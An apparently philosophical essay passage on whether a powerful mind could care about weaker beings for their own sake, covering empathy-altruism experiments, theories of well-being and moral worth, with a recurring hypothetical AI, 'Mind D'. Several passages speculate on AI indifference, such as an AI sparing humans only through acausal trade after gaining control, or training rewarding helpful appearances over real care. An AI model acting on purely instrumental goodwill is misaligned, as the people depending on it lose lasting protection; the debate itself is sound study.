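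Reliability matters only if evolution could have produced the loving design and if that design does not use much more energy. Sober and Wilson thought it met both conditions. Even a pleasure-seeking parent has to form beliefs about her children's safety and want them safe as a means to her own pleasure, so she already has most of what a loving parent needs. Sober and Wilson expected evolution to have given parents both the desire for pleasure and love for their children, since one can back up the other.

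In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich rejects the argument because it assumes that the pleasure-seeking parent's belief that helping will make her feel better is an ordinary one, which other things she learns could overturn. But her mind might store it in a separate compartment, where her other beliefs could not affect it. If each of her two extra steps then worked 99.9 percent of the time, she would fail in about 5.2 percent of emergencies, and selection would favor the loving parent only slightly.

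*Review of Unto Others* objects that parental care is the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest for ordinary evolutionary theory to explain. Even if Sober and Wilson are right, they have given a reason to expect parents to care about their children for the children's own sake. We need a further reason to expect such care for strangers, and still more to expect it for creatures of another species, such as ponies.

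Sober and Wilson turned to evolution partly because they thought experiments could not settle the question. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports their view that an egoist can always explain apparent altruism by inventing some psychological benefit for the helper. Another critic replied that their evolutionary argument relies on the same everyday assumptions about beliefs, desires and actions as the experiments do, so trusting one and dismissing the other is inconsistent. Even if an egoist keeps inventing benefits, researchers can test what each one implies.

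### Taking Elaine's place

Batson's research did this for one benefit after another. He hypothesised that empathy, by which he means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, produces an ultimate desire for that person's good. The most obvious egoistic alternative is that people help in order to stop feeling bad at the sight of someone suffering. If so, they should be just as happy to walk away.

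In 1981, Batson and colleagues showed 44 female students a recording of another student, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. The students believed they were watching a live broadcast and didn't know that Elaine was working with the researchers. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

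The experiment varied two things. To raise or lower empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, with values and interests either very like her own or very unlike them. To make escape easy or difficult, they told some students that they could leave if they refused to help, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

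| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18 percent (2 of 11) | 64 percent (7 of 11) |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91 percent (10 of 11) | 82 percent (9 of 11) |

When Elaine seemed unlike them, most students helped if they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer, but few did if they could leave. When she seemed like them, most helped in either case: 91 percent of those who could leave and 82 percent of those who couldn't. The groups were tiny, and the gap between those two percentages is one woman. But among students who were free to leave, 10 of 11 helped when Elaine seemed like them and only 2 of 11 when she didn't, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments with other situations and other ways of raising empathy.

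In one later experiment, the researchers told the students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to help only when they couldn't easily leave. This doesn't refute Batson, since an ultimate desire can be weaker than the fear of pain, just as D's 3 units of fondness did not outweigh a sacrifice of 5. But it suggests that the students' care, if it was terminal, had a fairly low limit.

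An egoist can reply that leaving the room might not have helped the students, because they expected to go on thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people expected to forget a sufferer, and found that empathy still led people to help when they expected to forget easily. Another experiment tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. Some had reason to think that nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused to meet her. Among these, students asked to imagine her feelings still offered her more of their time than those who had read her notes objectively.

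The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this research impressive but not conclusive. Many people believe that God punishes the unkind, so some students may have helped out of fear of punishment, even though the sealed envelopes would hide a refusal from other people. More importantly, the students may have had an ultimate desire to follow a norm, such as "help those who are suffering", and none for Elaine's good. Nearly all the experiments tested altruism against selfishness, so they provide little evidence about norms.

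### Caring about someone as part of oneself

In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They suggested that when people take another person's point of view, or feel close to them, they begin to see part of themselves in that person. They called this merging of identities "oneness", and did not mean that people confuse their bodies with other people's. If they are right, helping someone else may be partly a way of helping oneself, and it is no longer clear what "for the other's own sake" means.

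In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. The students chose one of seven levels of help, from nothing to a rent-free home, and rated their sympathy, sadness and distress. To measure oneness, the researchers asked the students to what extent they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person, and which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best described the relationship.

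Sympathy predicted helping, as Batson would expect. But when the researchers compared students who reported the same degree of oneness, sympathy no longer predicted helping, whereas oneness still did among equally sympathetic students. Two further studies gave similar results. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that sympathy is mainly a signal of oneness and does not itself lead people to help.

They also criticised Batson for dealing with rival explanations one at a time. He could show that fear of disapproval didn't explain why people helped Janet, and that a wish to escape didn't explain why they helped Elaine, but people might still have helped Janet to relieve their own sadness and Elaine for some other selfish reason. This is a good point, because people's motives vary with the situation. But their own study asked students what they would do for someone in an imagined crisis, and it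 is much easier to promise a rent-free home than to provide one. Close relationships also increase both sympathy and oneness, which makes the two hard to separate statistically.

*Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging* (Batson, 1997) tested this possibility in two experiments about a young woman in need. Half of the participants tried to stay objective and half imagined her feelings. Half believed she attended their own university and half believed she attended a rival one. In both experiments, people who felt more empathy were more willing to help, and none of three measures of merging could explain the connection. The connection was just as strong when participants believed she attended the rival university.

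Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, replied that a proper test must measure every plausible alternative to altruism well and control for all of them together. Maner, Luce and colleagues tried this in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping* and concluded that there was still no evidence for altruism. A preregistered 2018 study of 680 people did clearly confirm that empathy and helping are linked, but that result does not support Batson's explanation of the link.

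Oneness, as these studies measured it, probably doesn't make helping selfish. If Sophia saves money at 30 so that she can live comfortably at 70, she is looking after herself, because she and the old woman are the same person. Someone who picks two overlapping circles to describe a friendship doesn't believe that they and their friend are the same person. As the philosopher Joshua May points out, we would naturally conclude that anyone who did believe this was delusional. The circles may just measure closeness, and we can care about people we are close to for their own sakes.

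*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) offers a more plausible reading, in which a helper comes to see the other person as a fellow member of a group. On their account, the help is altruistic between individuals, because the helper wants the other person's good and not her own, but egoistic at the level of the group, because she wants that good as part of what is good for "us".

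If people help only those they can think of as "we", their care may be sincere and still never reach a creature outside the group, such as a pony. Batson's study of students from rival universities is only partly reassuring, because those students have far more in common with each other than a powerful mind has with a herd.

### Kind behaviour without a kind drive

Participants in the forum debate raised cases that the psychologists had no reason to consider. One participant imagined an agent that understands exactly what kindness is and behaves kindly, but has none of the drives that make people kind. It expects no favours and isn't manipulating anyone. Its makers may have built kind behaviour directly into it, or it may have taken a magical vow that it can't break.

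Such an agent would keep helping even if helping served no further goal, so it seems to pass the test for terminal care. But it may want only to perform kind acts, not for anyone to benefit from them. We could find out by letting someone else help first. A mind that wants the ponies to drink will be content to find the trough already full, whereas one that wants to do the watering itself will be disappointed or pour in more water anyway. Human desires can be just as hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, which some philosophers think is neither clearly selfish nor clearly unselfish.

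Another participant quoted a scene from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Harry tells the sinister Professor Quirrell that Quirrell overlooks nice ways of getting what he wants, even when they would work better. Quirrell agrees, thinks of some nice things he can do that day to further his plans, and suggests that he might practise acts of goodwill until such ideas come easily. His kindnesses are purely instrumental, though they may be pleasant for the people who receive them.

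### Trade, and changing places

People sometimes spare the weak after asking themselves how they would want to be treated if their positions were reversed. A mind can reason this way from several different motives. It may imagine what the weak feel and so come to care about them. It may follow a principle of fairness without having any feelings about them. Or it may be making a sort of bargain, helping them because it expects that a stronger being would then do the same for it.

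We can tell the bargain from the others by removing the prospect of any return. If a bargaining mind became certain that nobody would ever treat it better for how it treated the ponies, it would have no reason to keep its side. A fair mind would still ask how it would wish to be treated, and a caring mind would still want the ponies to drink.

The parties to the bargain might not need to meet. In what some theorists call acausal trade, each party does what the other would want because it predicts that the other would do the same for it. An AI might spare humans because it predicts that they would have set something aside for AIs like it if they had kept control of the world. Habryka thought this was a stronger reason than kindness to expect an AI to spare people, though he also found it somewhat circular. Humans have something to offer only if they had a real chance of keeping control, and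 that depends on whether they could have worked out how to build safe AI.

Christiano said it is hard to distinguish human kindness from reasoning about reversed positions. He didn't think the distinction mattered much to his argument, except that we should avoid counting the same reason twice. Suppose an observer sees how people treat the weak and concludes that there is a 30 percent chance that an AI will be kind. The observer also sees a 30 percent chance that it will spare the weak because positions could have been reversed. If these reasons are independent, the chance that at least one will lead the AI to spare the weak is 51 percent. But if people treat the weak well largely because they imagine changing places, the observer has counted one motive twice, and the chance may be little more than 30 percent.

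### When the other party can't repay

One participant in these debates observed that niceness comes easily to agents of similar strength, because behaving nicely is then the best way to pursue many different goals. Niceness is much harder to explain when one agent is far stronger than the rest. A simple model of reciprocity shows why.

Suppose that helping costs a mind k each year, that the other party gives back r each year for as long as the help continues, and that a benefit next year counts for d times as much as the same benefit now, with d less than 1. If the mind stops helping this year, it saves k at once, but it loses r − k in every later year. Those losses are worth d(r − k)/(1 − d) today. Helping is therefore the better policy when

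k < d(r − k)/(1 − d), which simplifies to k < d · r

If the ponies' grazing is worth 10 to D each year, and d is 0.9, D will pay up to 9 to keep the herd alive. If the ponies grow too old to graze, r falls to zero, and D will pay nothing, however patient it is. The return can also shrink while the ponies work as hard as ever. If D invents a machine that clears the brush for 2 a year, the grazing is worth at most 2 a year to D, because D could replace it for that much. As a mind grows more capable, more and more of the help it once needed will lose value to it in this way.

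Third parties can sometimes give a mind a selfish reason to treat the weak well. A man who starves his dog may lose his friends, so he has a reason to feed it even though the dog can't repay him. But this works only if he needs his friends' good opinion, and a mind stronger than everyone else may not need anyone's. If it doesn't and is still pseudokind towards weak agents, it must have some other reason.

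People sometimes look after those who will never repay them, such as the dying. Christiano made this point against the view that kindness comes from moral norms people developed by living together, and that AIs will have no such history. He noted that human kindness already extends to creatures that took no part in that history. So if kindness began as a form of exchange, it is no longer limited to those who can give something back.

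### How a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport described this kind of change in 1937 and called it the functional autonomy of motives. One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker on land, but he still longs for the sea. He first wanted the sea as a means to an income, but his longing no longer depends on that income. The test for terminal desires classifies his longing correctly, because the test is about what a desire depends on now rather than how it began.

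Care for others could develop in the same way. A farmer who has fed a horse for twenty years to keep it fit for ploughing may go on feeding it after he buys a tractor. This may be partly habit, but habit is a poor explanation if he sits up all night trying one remedy after another when the horse falls ill.

Piccinini and Schulz (2019), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think that the origin of a desire still matters. If an organism acquires an ultimate desire for others' good because having it brought rewards, they call this "non-classical" altruism, since its history has a trace of selfishness, but they still count it as altruism. Such a history may reduce the credit a helper deserves, but it does not make the desire a means to something else.

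Care for its own sake can also turn into care for the sake of a reward. Children as young as eighteen months will cross a room, without being asked, to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped. There is some evidence that rewarding them for helping crowds out the motive they already had, so a carer who rewards every kindness may teach a child to expect a reward for helping.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that an AI need not follow the farmer's path. Niceness helped our ancestors win allies, but he points out that other traits could do this too. A mind could build a reputation for honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge completely with its allies, all without caring about anyone else's aims. An AI being trained to be helpful may find a better way to earn the reward before it comes to value helpfulness for its own sake.

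Soares also thinks that humans came to be kind partly because of how their minds are built. People probably use much the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might model people differently and have nothing that works as pain does in us. It might still come to value some means for their own sake, but they could be different means, and the resulting values might have little to do with kindness.

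Soares admits that each of his specific stories is implausible, and offers them to show how much depends on details. They support his claim that care need not become terminal, but they are weaker evidence that it won't. People seem able to acquire ultimate desires for another's good by learning from rewards, and engineers also train AIs with rewards. The difficulty is that helpful behaviour earns the same reward whether an AI cares about people, wants the reward or wants to look good.

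Soares expects that even if an AI came to care, its care might not survive self-examination. The AI might notice that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed a similar inconsistency might decide to be nicer to people they can't see, but the AI might resolve it by dropping niceness altogether. Or it might conclude from game theory that there are better tools for dealing with others, and remove its kindness as a mistake.

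To make this more believable, Soares describes a person who greatly enjoys sneering at rival groups but has a slight doubt about it. After reflecting, the person acts on the doubt and gives up sneering. Soares uses the case to show that the stronger motive doesn't always prevail when a mind examines itself. But the weaker motive in this case is also the kinder one, so reflection could either strengthen or remove a slight concern for others.

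## Valuing preferences satisfied only as a byproduct

Suppose the channel Mind D opens for its brush-clearing ponies runs past a village. D has never thought about the villagers, but they draw water from the channel, so this benefit is purely a byproduct of D's precautions against fire. The villagers most need to know how much better off the water makes them, and for how long.

### Dinner from the butcher

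Adam Smith gave the standard example of such a benefit in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter that AdamSmithWorks reproduces, he says that people need one another's help almost constantly but can't expect to get it from benevolence alone, so they get most of it by offering something in return. In one of his best-known passages, according to Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker*, he says that we owe our dinner to these tradesmen's regard for their own interest. The butcher wants his customer to buy a chop. It makes no difference to him whether she eats it or gives it to the dog, unless a bad chop would make her stop buying from him, so her being well fed is a byproduct of his earning a living.

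On the simplest desire theory of well-being, the customer's life goes better whenever something she wants comes about. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that on standard versions of the theory, the desired state of affairs only has to occur, and she need not feel fulfilled. Most desire theorists would add that satisfying a stronger desire does more good. It doesn't matter who brought the state of affairs about, or why. If she wanted a chop and has one, satisfying that desire does her as much good as it would if a friend had cooked the chop out of love.

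This indifference to causes can lead to strange results. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, so that she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The doses give her no pleasure but are always available. If we add up satisfied desires, the injection improves her life, because the daily satisfactions outweigh her regret at being an addict. Parfit found this implausible and preferred to count only what people want for their lives, or for large parts of them, considered as a whole.

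On the adding-up version, a trader who created a craving and then sold what satisfied it would be a great benefactor. This is implausible whatever his motive. A doting uncle who gave his nephews the same injections, sincerely believing that satisfied cravings were good for them, would do them no more good than the trader. Parfit's remedy is also limited because, as Heathwood points out, some of us don't or can't have preferences about our lives as a whole. Ponies presumably can't, so a desire theory has to count their particular desires, such as wanting a drink in July.

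A byproduct may also arrive at the wrong time. Parfit notes that we want some desires fulfilled only if we still have them. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. Thirst seems to be such a desire. If D opens the sluice in October because a late dry wind has raised the risk of fire, the water does nothing for the thirst the ponies felt in July. A satisfied preference can count in full whatever caused it, but a mind aiming at something else may not notice that the preference has gone.

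### The stranger's cure

Parfit's best-known objection to the simple desire theory concerns a desire satisfied as a byproduct. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, although he never hears of it. He thought this implausible and rejected the theory. Philosophers often call this the case of the stranger on the train, but Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, points out that the train comes from an earlier passage in Parfit's book, where the stranger describes her ambitions and Parfit wants her to succeed.

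Suppose that doctors who had never heard of Parfit cured the stranger, satisfying Parfit's wish purely as a byproduct. We can test whether this makes the satisfaction worthless by changing the doctors' motive. Suppose they were old friends of Parfit's who cured the stranger entirely for Parfit's sake, but died before they could tell him. His life seems to go no better than before. Now suppose the doctors had never heard of Parfit, but he reads about the cure in a newspaper and is delighted. Heathwood finds it more plausible that Parfit benefits if he learns of the cure, and the doctors' ignorance of him doesn't seem to reduce that benefit. The trouble in the original case is therefore the distance between the cure and Parfit's own life, though the stranger gains in every version.

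Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with this distance, but Heathwood's guide to Parfit reports that none has won general acceptance. Parfit's own proposal, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. But fans seem to gain something when their team wins, even though the result isn't about their lives. The players may want only the trophy, in which case the fans' satisfaction is a byproduct too. Another proposal counts a satisfied desire only if the person is aware of it or it affects her experience. This gives the right answer about the cure, but it implies that a man whose wife has an affair suffers no harm if he never finds out and it never affects his experience. A few philosophers accept that the cure makes Parfit's life better.

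None of these proposals depends on whether anyone intended the benefit. The villagers' water easily meets the conditions of all of them, because the villagers drink it themselves and know they have it.

### Pleasure, and things that are good for us anyway

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes hedonism as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For hedonists, a byproduct is worth the pleasure it brings and the pain it relieves. The butcher's chop does as much good as an equally enjoyable chop from a friend, and a cure nobody tells us about does us no good. A hedonist must also say that faked affection is as good as real affection while it lasts, if the victim feels the same and never finds out.

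Many people reject that last conclusion. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing they were on it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Someone on the machine could enjoy a friend's company every evening without having a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly because of this example, since hedonists can question how far we should trust our intuitions about it.

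Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Byproducts can supply some of these goods. If a merchant builds a library to outshine his rivals, its readers still learn from the books, though the library doesn't make him their friend. Parfit includes being deceived and being manipulated among the things that might be bad for us, so a list theorist may also care about how a benefit reaches us. Some philosophers combine the theories and say that the items on the list do us good only if we enjoy or want them, which would mean that the library does no good for a man who hates reading.

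| What the recipient gains from | A butcher's chop | A stranger's cure, if never told | Faked affection, if never discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The pleasure of eating it | Nothing | As much as from real affection, if it feels the same |
| Simple desire theory | A satisfied desire | A satisfied desire | The wish for real affection goes unsatisfied |
| Success Theory | A satisfied desire | Nothing | The wish for real affection goes unsatisfied |
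| Objective list that includes friendship | Whatever it adds to the goods on the list | Nothing | No friendship, and perhaps the harm of deception |

The theories agree that a customer can gain a great deal from the butcher even if the butcher is thinking only of his own income. They disagree most about affection, where the benefit depends on what the other person thinks and feels.

### Wanting to be cared about

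Another of Parfit's examples illustrates this difference. For fifty years, a man's two strongest desires are that Venice be saved from destruction and that he be one of its saviours. Suppose that a shipping company, wanting only to protect its docks, builds a barrier that keeps out the sea and makes all his efforts unnecessary. The company satisfies his desire about the outcome, that Venice be saved, but not his desire to help save it.

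A wish to be cared about also concerns why a benefit is given. A woman in hospital may want company in the afternoons, and she may also want her son to visit because he cares how she is. If he comes only to protect his inheritance, he satisfies the first wish but not the second. We can usually tell such wishes apart by asking whether the person would be just as satisfied if the benefit had come about by accident. Thirsty villagers would be content with water from a burst pipe, but the mother would not be content to learn that her son had ended up at her bedside by mistake.

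Strictly, even a loving son may satisfy her wish to be loved as a byproduct, because he is thinking about her recovery and not about that wish. This does no harm, because her wish requires only that her good be one of the things he wants for its own sake. The inheritance-hunter doesn't meet this condition, and neither does D in its dealings with the village.

How much the recipient loses when nobody cares about her depends on how much she wanted someone to care. Few people mind whether their baker loves them, and some would much rather he didn't. A proud man who can pay for his bread is better off buying it from a self-interested baker, because he then owes the baker nothing, whereas a gift might humiliate him. The ponies probably have no opinion about anyone's motives, though they may enjoy gentle handling, which D could provide for its own reasons. An objective-list theorist could still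 hold that being loved is good for a pony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers would use one theory of well-being for humans and another for other animals. On that approach, being loved might matter for the villagers but not for the ponies.

Someone may feel that a valley where nobody cares about the ponies lacks something, even if they have all they could want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good for someone from other kinds of goodness, such as the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a valley with a loving keeper might be better than one with a merely useful keeper, though no better for any animal in it. Welfarists, who think well-being is the only value, would deny this. Those who accept it should count this extra value separately from the ponies' gains, since the ponies don't receive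 it.

### How long the help will last

This summer's water may be worth the same whatever led D to supply it, but D's reasons still affect how much water will come in later summers. Suppose that help is worth 100 a year, that the first year's help is certain, and that after each year there is a probability h that the help ends for good. The second year's help arrives with probability 1 − h, the third year's with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The expected total is

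100 + 100(1 − h) + 100(1 − h)² + … = 100/h

If h is 20 percent, the expected total is 500. If h is 2 percent, it is 5,000.

D will stop helping once it no longer needs the grazing, whereas a terminal carer would stop only if it lost control of the water or ceased to care. If D's h is 20 percent and the carer's is 2 percent, the carer's help is worth ten times as much in the long run, though both provide 100 this year. Pettit thinks robust help is also better in itself, but someone who disagrees still has good reason to prefer the carer.

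The full difference appears only if the recipients live long enough to receive all the help. Over ten years, D's help has an expected worth of about 446 and the carer's about 915. For an old pony with ten years left to live, the carer is therefore only about twice as good.

The mind may also stop satisfying the creatures' preferences if it finds something it likes better than the creatures. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano pointed out that cow-shaped objects could satisfy a taste for cows' appearance better than real cows do. A mind that kept cows only for their appearance might feed them well until it learned to make such objects.

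Some byproducts are much more fragile than others. If a mind's reservoir leaks into the ponies' stream, the mind is losing water it wanted to keep and will probably mend the leak as soon as it notices. If a mind pumps water through its machines to cool them, it may have no further use for the outflow, and the ponies can drink it for as long as the machines run. If this arrangement has only a 1 percent chance of ending each year, its expected worth is 10,000.

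By comparison, a carer who loves the ponies but whose enthusiasms rarely last might have a 20 percent chance of losing interest each year. The carer's help has an expected worth of only 500, and the cooling water is worth twenty times as much. Terminal care can fade even after a long time. In Parfit's continuation of the Venice example, the man is gripped by a new passion after fifty years and no longer cares what happens to the city. Smith's butcher has a steadier motive for serving his customers, because he has to pay the rent however he feels about them.

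An observer often won't know how fragile a link is. If h is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent, the expected total is the average of 5,000 and 500, which is 2,750. Averaging the two probabilities first would wrongly give about 909, the total for an h of 11 percent. Most of the expected value comes from the 2 percent case, where the link lasts longer, even though both cases are equally likely.

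Experience can reduce this doubt. If the help has continued through ten chances to end, the observer should be about 88 percent confident that h is 2 percent. The observer still can't tell from the record whether the help comes from love or is a stable byproduct.

People may also try to judge the motive directly. *Niceness is unnatural* considers the argument that humans can detect those who want to make deals without caring about the other party, and that such people do less well as a result. Where that is true, a person who wants lasting partners has a reason to care about them and to let them see it. But this depends on the partners being able to go elsewhere. The ponies can't, because they have only one sluice, while a customer who distrusts one butcher can try another.

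### Adding up the villagers' gains

The villagers can now work out that the water from D's channel is worth 100 a year to them, compared with what they would have had without it.

The villagers should count that benefit only once. They want full buckets because they want to drink, so valuing both the buckets and the drink would count the same good twice. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski there. If she has to cancel her trip, the snow does her no good. Desire theorists therefore usually count only what people want for its own sake. The villagers should also choose one account of well-being before they begin. Otherwise they might count a drink both as a satisfied desire and as a pleasure, which is correct only if their theory treats these as separate goods.

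Double counting can also happen when a helper has two reasons for the same act. Suppose D had its fear of fire, with a 20 percent chance of ending each year, and also an independent fondness for the ponies, with a 2 percent chance. Either reason would be enough to keep the water flowing, and neither would return once it had gone. Adding 500 to 5,000 would give the herd 5,500, but this counts the years in which both reasons hold twice. The chance that at least one reason ends in a given year is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or 21.6 percent, so the correct total is

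100 × (1/0.2 + 1/0.02 − 1/0.216) ≈ 5,037

The fear of fire adds only about 37 to what the fondness would have provided alone.

Next, the villagers must allow for the chance that D's goal stops bringing them water. D has no such fondness for the villagers, so their water ends if D stops watering the herd, which has a 20 percent chance of happening each year. Even if D continues, it might send the water by a route that misses the village. If the chance of that is about 6 percent a year, the villagers' water has roughly a 25 percent chance of ending each year, and its expected worth falls to 400. Their supply is less secure than the ponies' because it depends on the route as well as on everything the ponies' supply depends on.

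Then they should subtract any harms that come with the water. The ponies trample the village gardens on their way to drink, which does 30 worth of damage a year. If the trampling ends when the water does, the expected damage is 120. The villagers have also let their old wells silt up, and when the channel closes they will have to spend 150 digging them out. The calculation assumes that the channel will close eventually, so they should count this loss in full. That leaves 130. If restoring the wells cost more than 280, the villagers would have been better off without the channel. D has no reason to keep the ponies out of the gardens or to warn the village before it closes the sluice, because it wasn't trying to help the villagers.

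Finally, they should add value for being cared about only if the mind does care. The villagers would value being cared about at 20 a year, but D doesn't know they exist, so the total stays at 130. If D found out about them and sent friendly messages to keep them quiet, a hedonist could count the pleasure the messages gave while the pretence lasted, but on a desire theory the villagers' wish to be cared about would still be unsatisfied.

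For comparison, imagine a terminal carer that supplies the same water through the same channel, does the same damage, and has a 2 percent chance of stopping each year.

| | Mind D, 25 percent chance of stopping | Terminal carer, 2 percent chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Water, 100 a year | 400 | 5,000 |
| Trampled gardens, 30 a year | −120 | −1,500 |
| Restoring the wells, once | −150 | −150 |
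| Being cared about, 20 a year | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 130 | 4,350 |

The carer's help is worth 4,220 more than D's, and only 1,000 of that is the value of being cared about. The other 3,220 comes from the water lasting longer. A real carer would probably also put up a fence to protect the gardens, which could save the villagers up to 1,500 more. But if the carer were as likely as D to stop, and did the same damage, its help would be worth only 210.

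## Deciding how much credit the helper earns

Mind D's channel leaves the villagers better off, but they may not owe D any thanks, because D was only trying to protect its buildings. Suppose two people each send £50 to a famine charity, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it for tax reasons. Both gifts buy the same amount of food, but most of us would think better of the compassionate donor.

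Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) uses a similar pair of donors to separate an action's moral desirability from its moral worth. Desirability concerns whether the action is right, or the best one available. Moral worth is how much praise or blame the person deserves for doing it. Philosophers can accept this distinction even if they disagree about what makes actions right. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought a motive makes no difference to whether an action is right but a great difference to what we should think of the person who does it.

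### The shopkeeper and the friend of humanity

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. Kant accepts that the customers get honest service and that the merchant does what duty requires. But he thinks the merchant's honesty has no moral worth, since the merchant acts from neither duty nor affection for the customers.

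Kant's other case is more controversial. A sympathetic man has no selfish aim and simply enjoys making people happy. Kant says that his help deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He compares sympathy with the desire for honour, which is also an inclination and does good only when it happens to aim at something useful. He then imagines that grief has made the same man indifferent to other people's troubles, but that the man makes himself help them anyway, purely because he ought to. Kant says that the man's help has real moral worth only in this second situation.

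Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, defends Kant by arguing that when sympathy leads to a right action, the rightness is partly luck. In one of her examples, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and feels an immediate urge to help. Sympathy would produce the same urge whether the stranger was a porter or a thief. A person who also cared about acting rightly would want to know what the stranger was carrying. For Herman, an action has moral worth when the helper's interest in doing right makes it no accident that the action is right. She doesn't think duty has to be the only motive, so a man can be fond of the person he helps and still earn esteem.

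Kant thought that our duties concerning animals are duties to ourselves, but suppose that D ought to water the ponies. Like the merchant, D then does what it should, but Kant and Herman would give it no moral credit. Kant also calls such agreement with duty "contingent and precarious", because a motive that isn't moral will sometimes produce right actions but more often wrong ones. D, for example, opens the sluice only while grazing is its best protection against fire. Kant is nearly as strict with a mind that waters the ponies because it loves them. He would praise and encourage it but not esteem it.

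### A visitor who came out of duty

That last verdict seems wrong to many people, and a case in Stocker (1976), *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, helps to explain why. A patient is recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith comes across town to visit him again. The patient thanks him so warmly that Smith protests that he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty until he realises that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because he cared about this patient in particular.

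Smith has done the right thing, and his motive isn't selfish. The visit was as good as a friend's until he explained why he came. The patient is still disappointed, because he had thought a friend wanted to see him. Stocker argues that people need some harmony between what they value and what motivates them, and that modern ethical theories make this hard. If Smith values friendship but acts only to do his duty, or only to produce as much good as possible, he won't have the friendship.

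A follower of Kant can reply that Smith may visit out of affection and rely on duty when the affection fails. Critics answer that this permission isn't enough, because a theory that gives moral worth only to the dutiful visit still ranks Smith above a loving friend. Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate credit from warm thanks. Smith may deserve a good deal of credit for crossing town when he would rather have stayed at home, even though the patient has less reason to feel towards him as he would towards a friend. D would deserve neither credit nor warm thanks, because he would visit only to find out how soon the patient could get back to clearing brush.

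### Goodwill and gratitude

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson (1963) explains gratitude and resentment as responses to other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident. Likewise, if someone's actions bring me something I want, I am better off whatever he intended. I have reason to be grateful if he meant to benefit me out of goodwill, but none if the benefit was an incidental result of a plan with some other aim.

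This describes the villagers' water almost exactly, so on Strawson's view they owe D no gratitude. The ponies' case is slightly different because D intends them to drink, but for the sake of its buildings, so the goodwill is still missing. Strawson adds that good manners and much of what we call kindness benefit people mainly by showing them a certain attitude, and D has no such attitude to show.

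Strawson also lists excuses that make resentment inappropriate, including "He didn't know". While D is unaware of the village, the villagers can regret their trampled gardens but have no grounds to resent D. They would have grounds if D learned about them and then shut the sluice without warning because their wells didn't interest it. He thinks we expect at least some goodwill from anyone we deal with, and D would be showing none.

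D may be the wrong sort of thing to thank or resent. Strawson contrasts gratitude and resentment with an "objective" attitude, which we tend to take towards small children and people with severe mental disorders. When we take this attitude, we see another person as someone to manage, treat or take precautions against, and we can feel pity or fear but not gratitude. The villagers could see D this way, keeping their old wells clear and watching the water level as they watch the weather. Those precautions would be sensible whatever they thought of D. But if D fully understands why the villagers object and just doesn't care, it has little in common with a small child, and the villagers' resentment seems fair.

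### Responding to the right reasons

The patient is disappointed that Smith acts from duty, and Kant's sympathetic man seems to deserve more credit than Kant allows. Arpaly's account of credit fits both cases better. A person deserves praise for a right action if she does it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the more deeply she cares about those reasons. She doesn't have to think of them as moral reasons.

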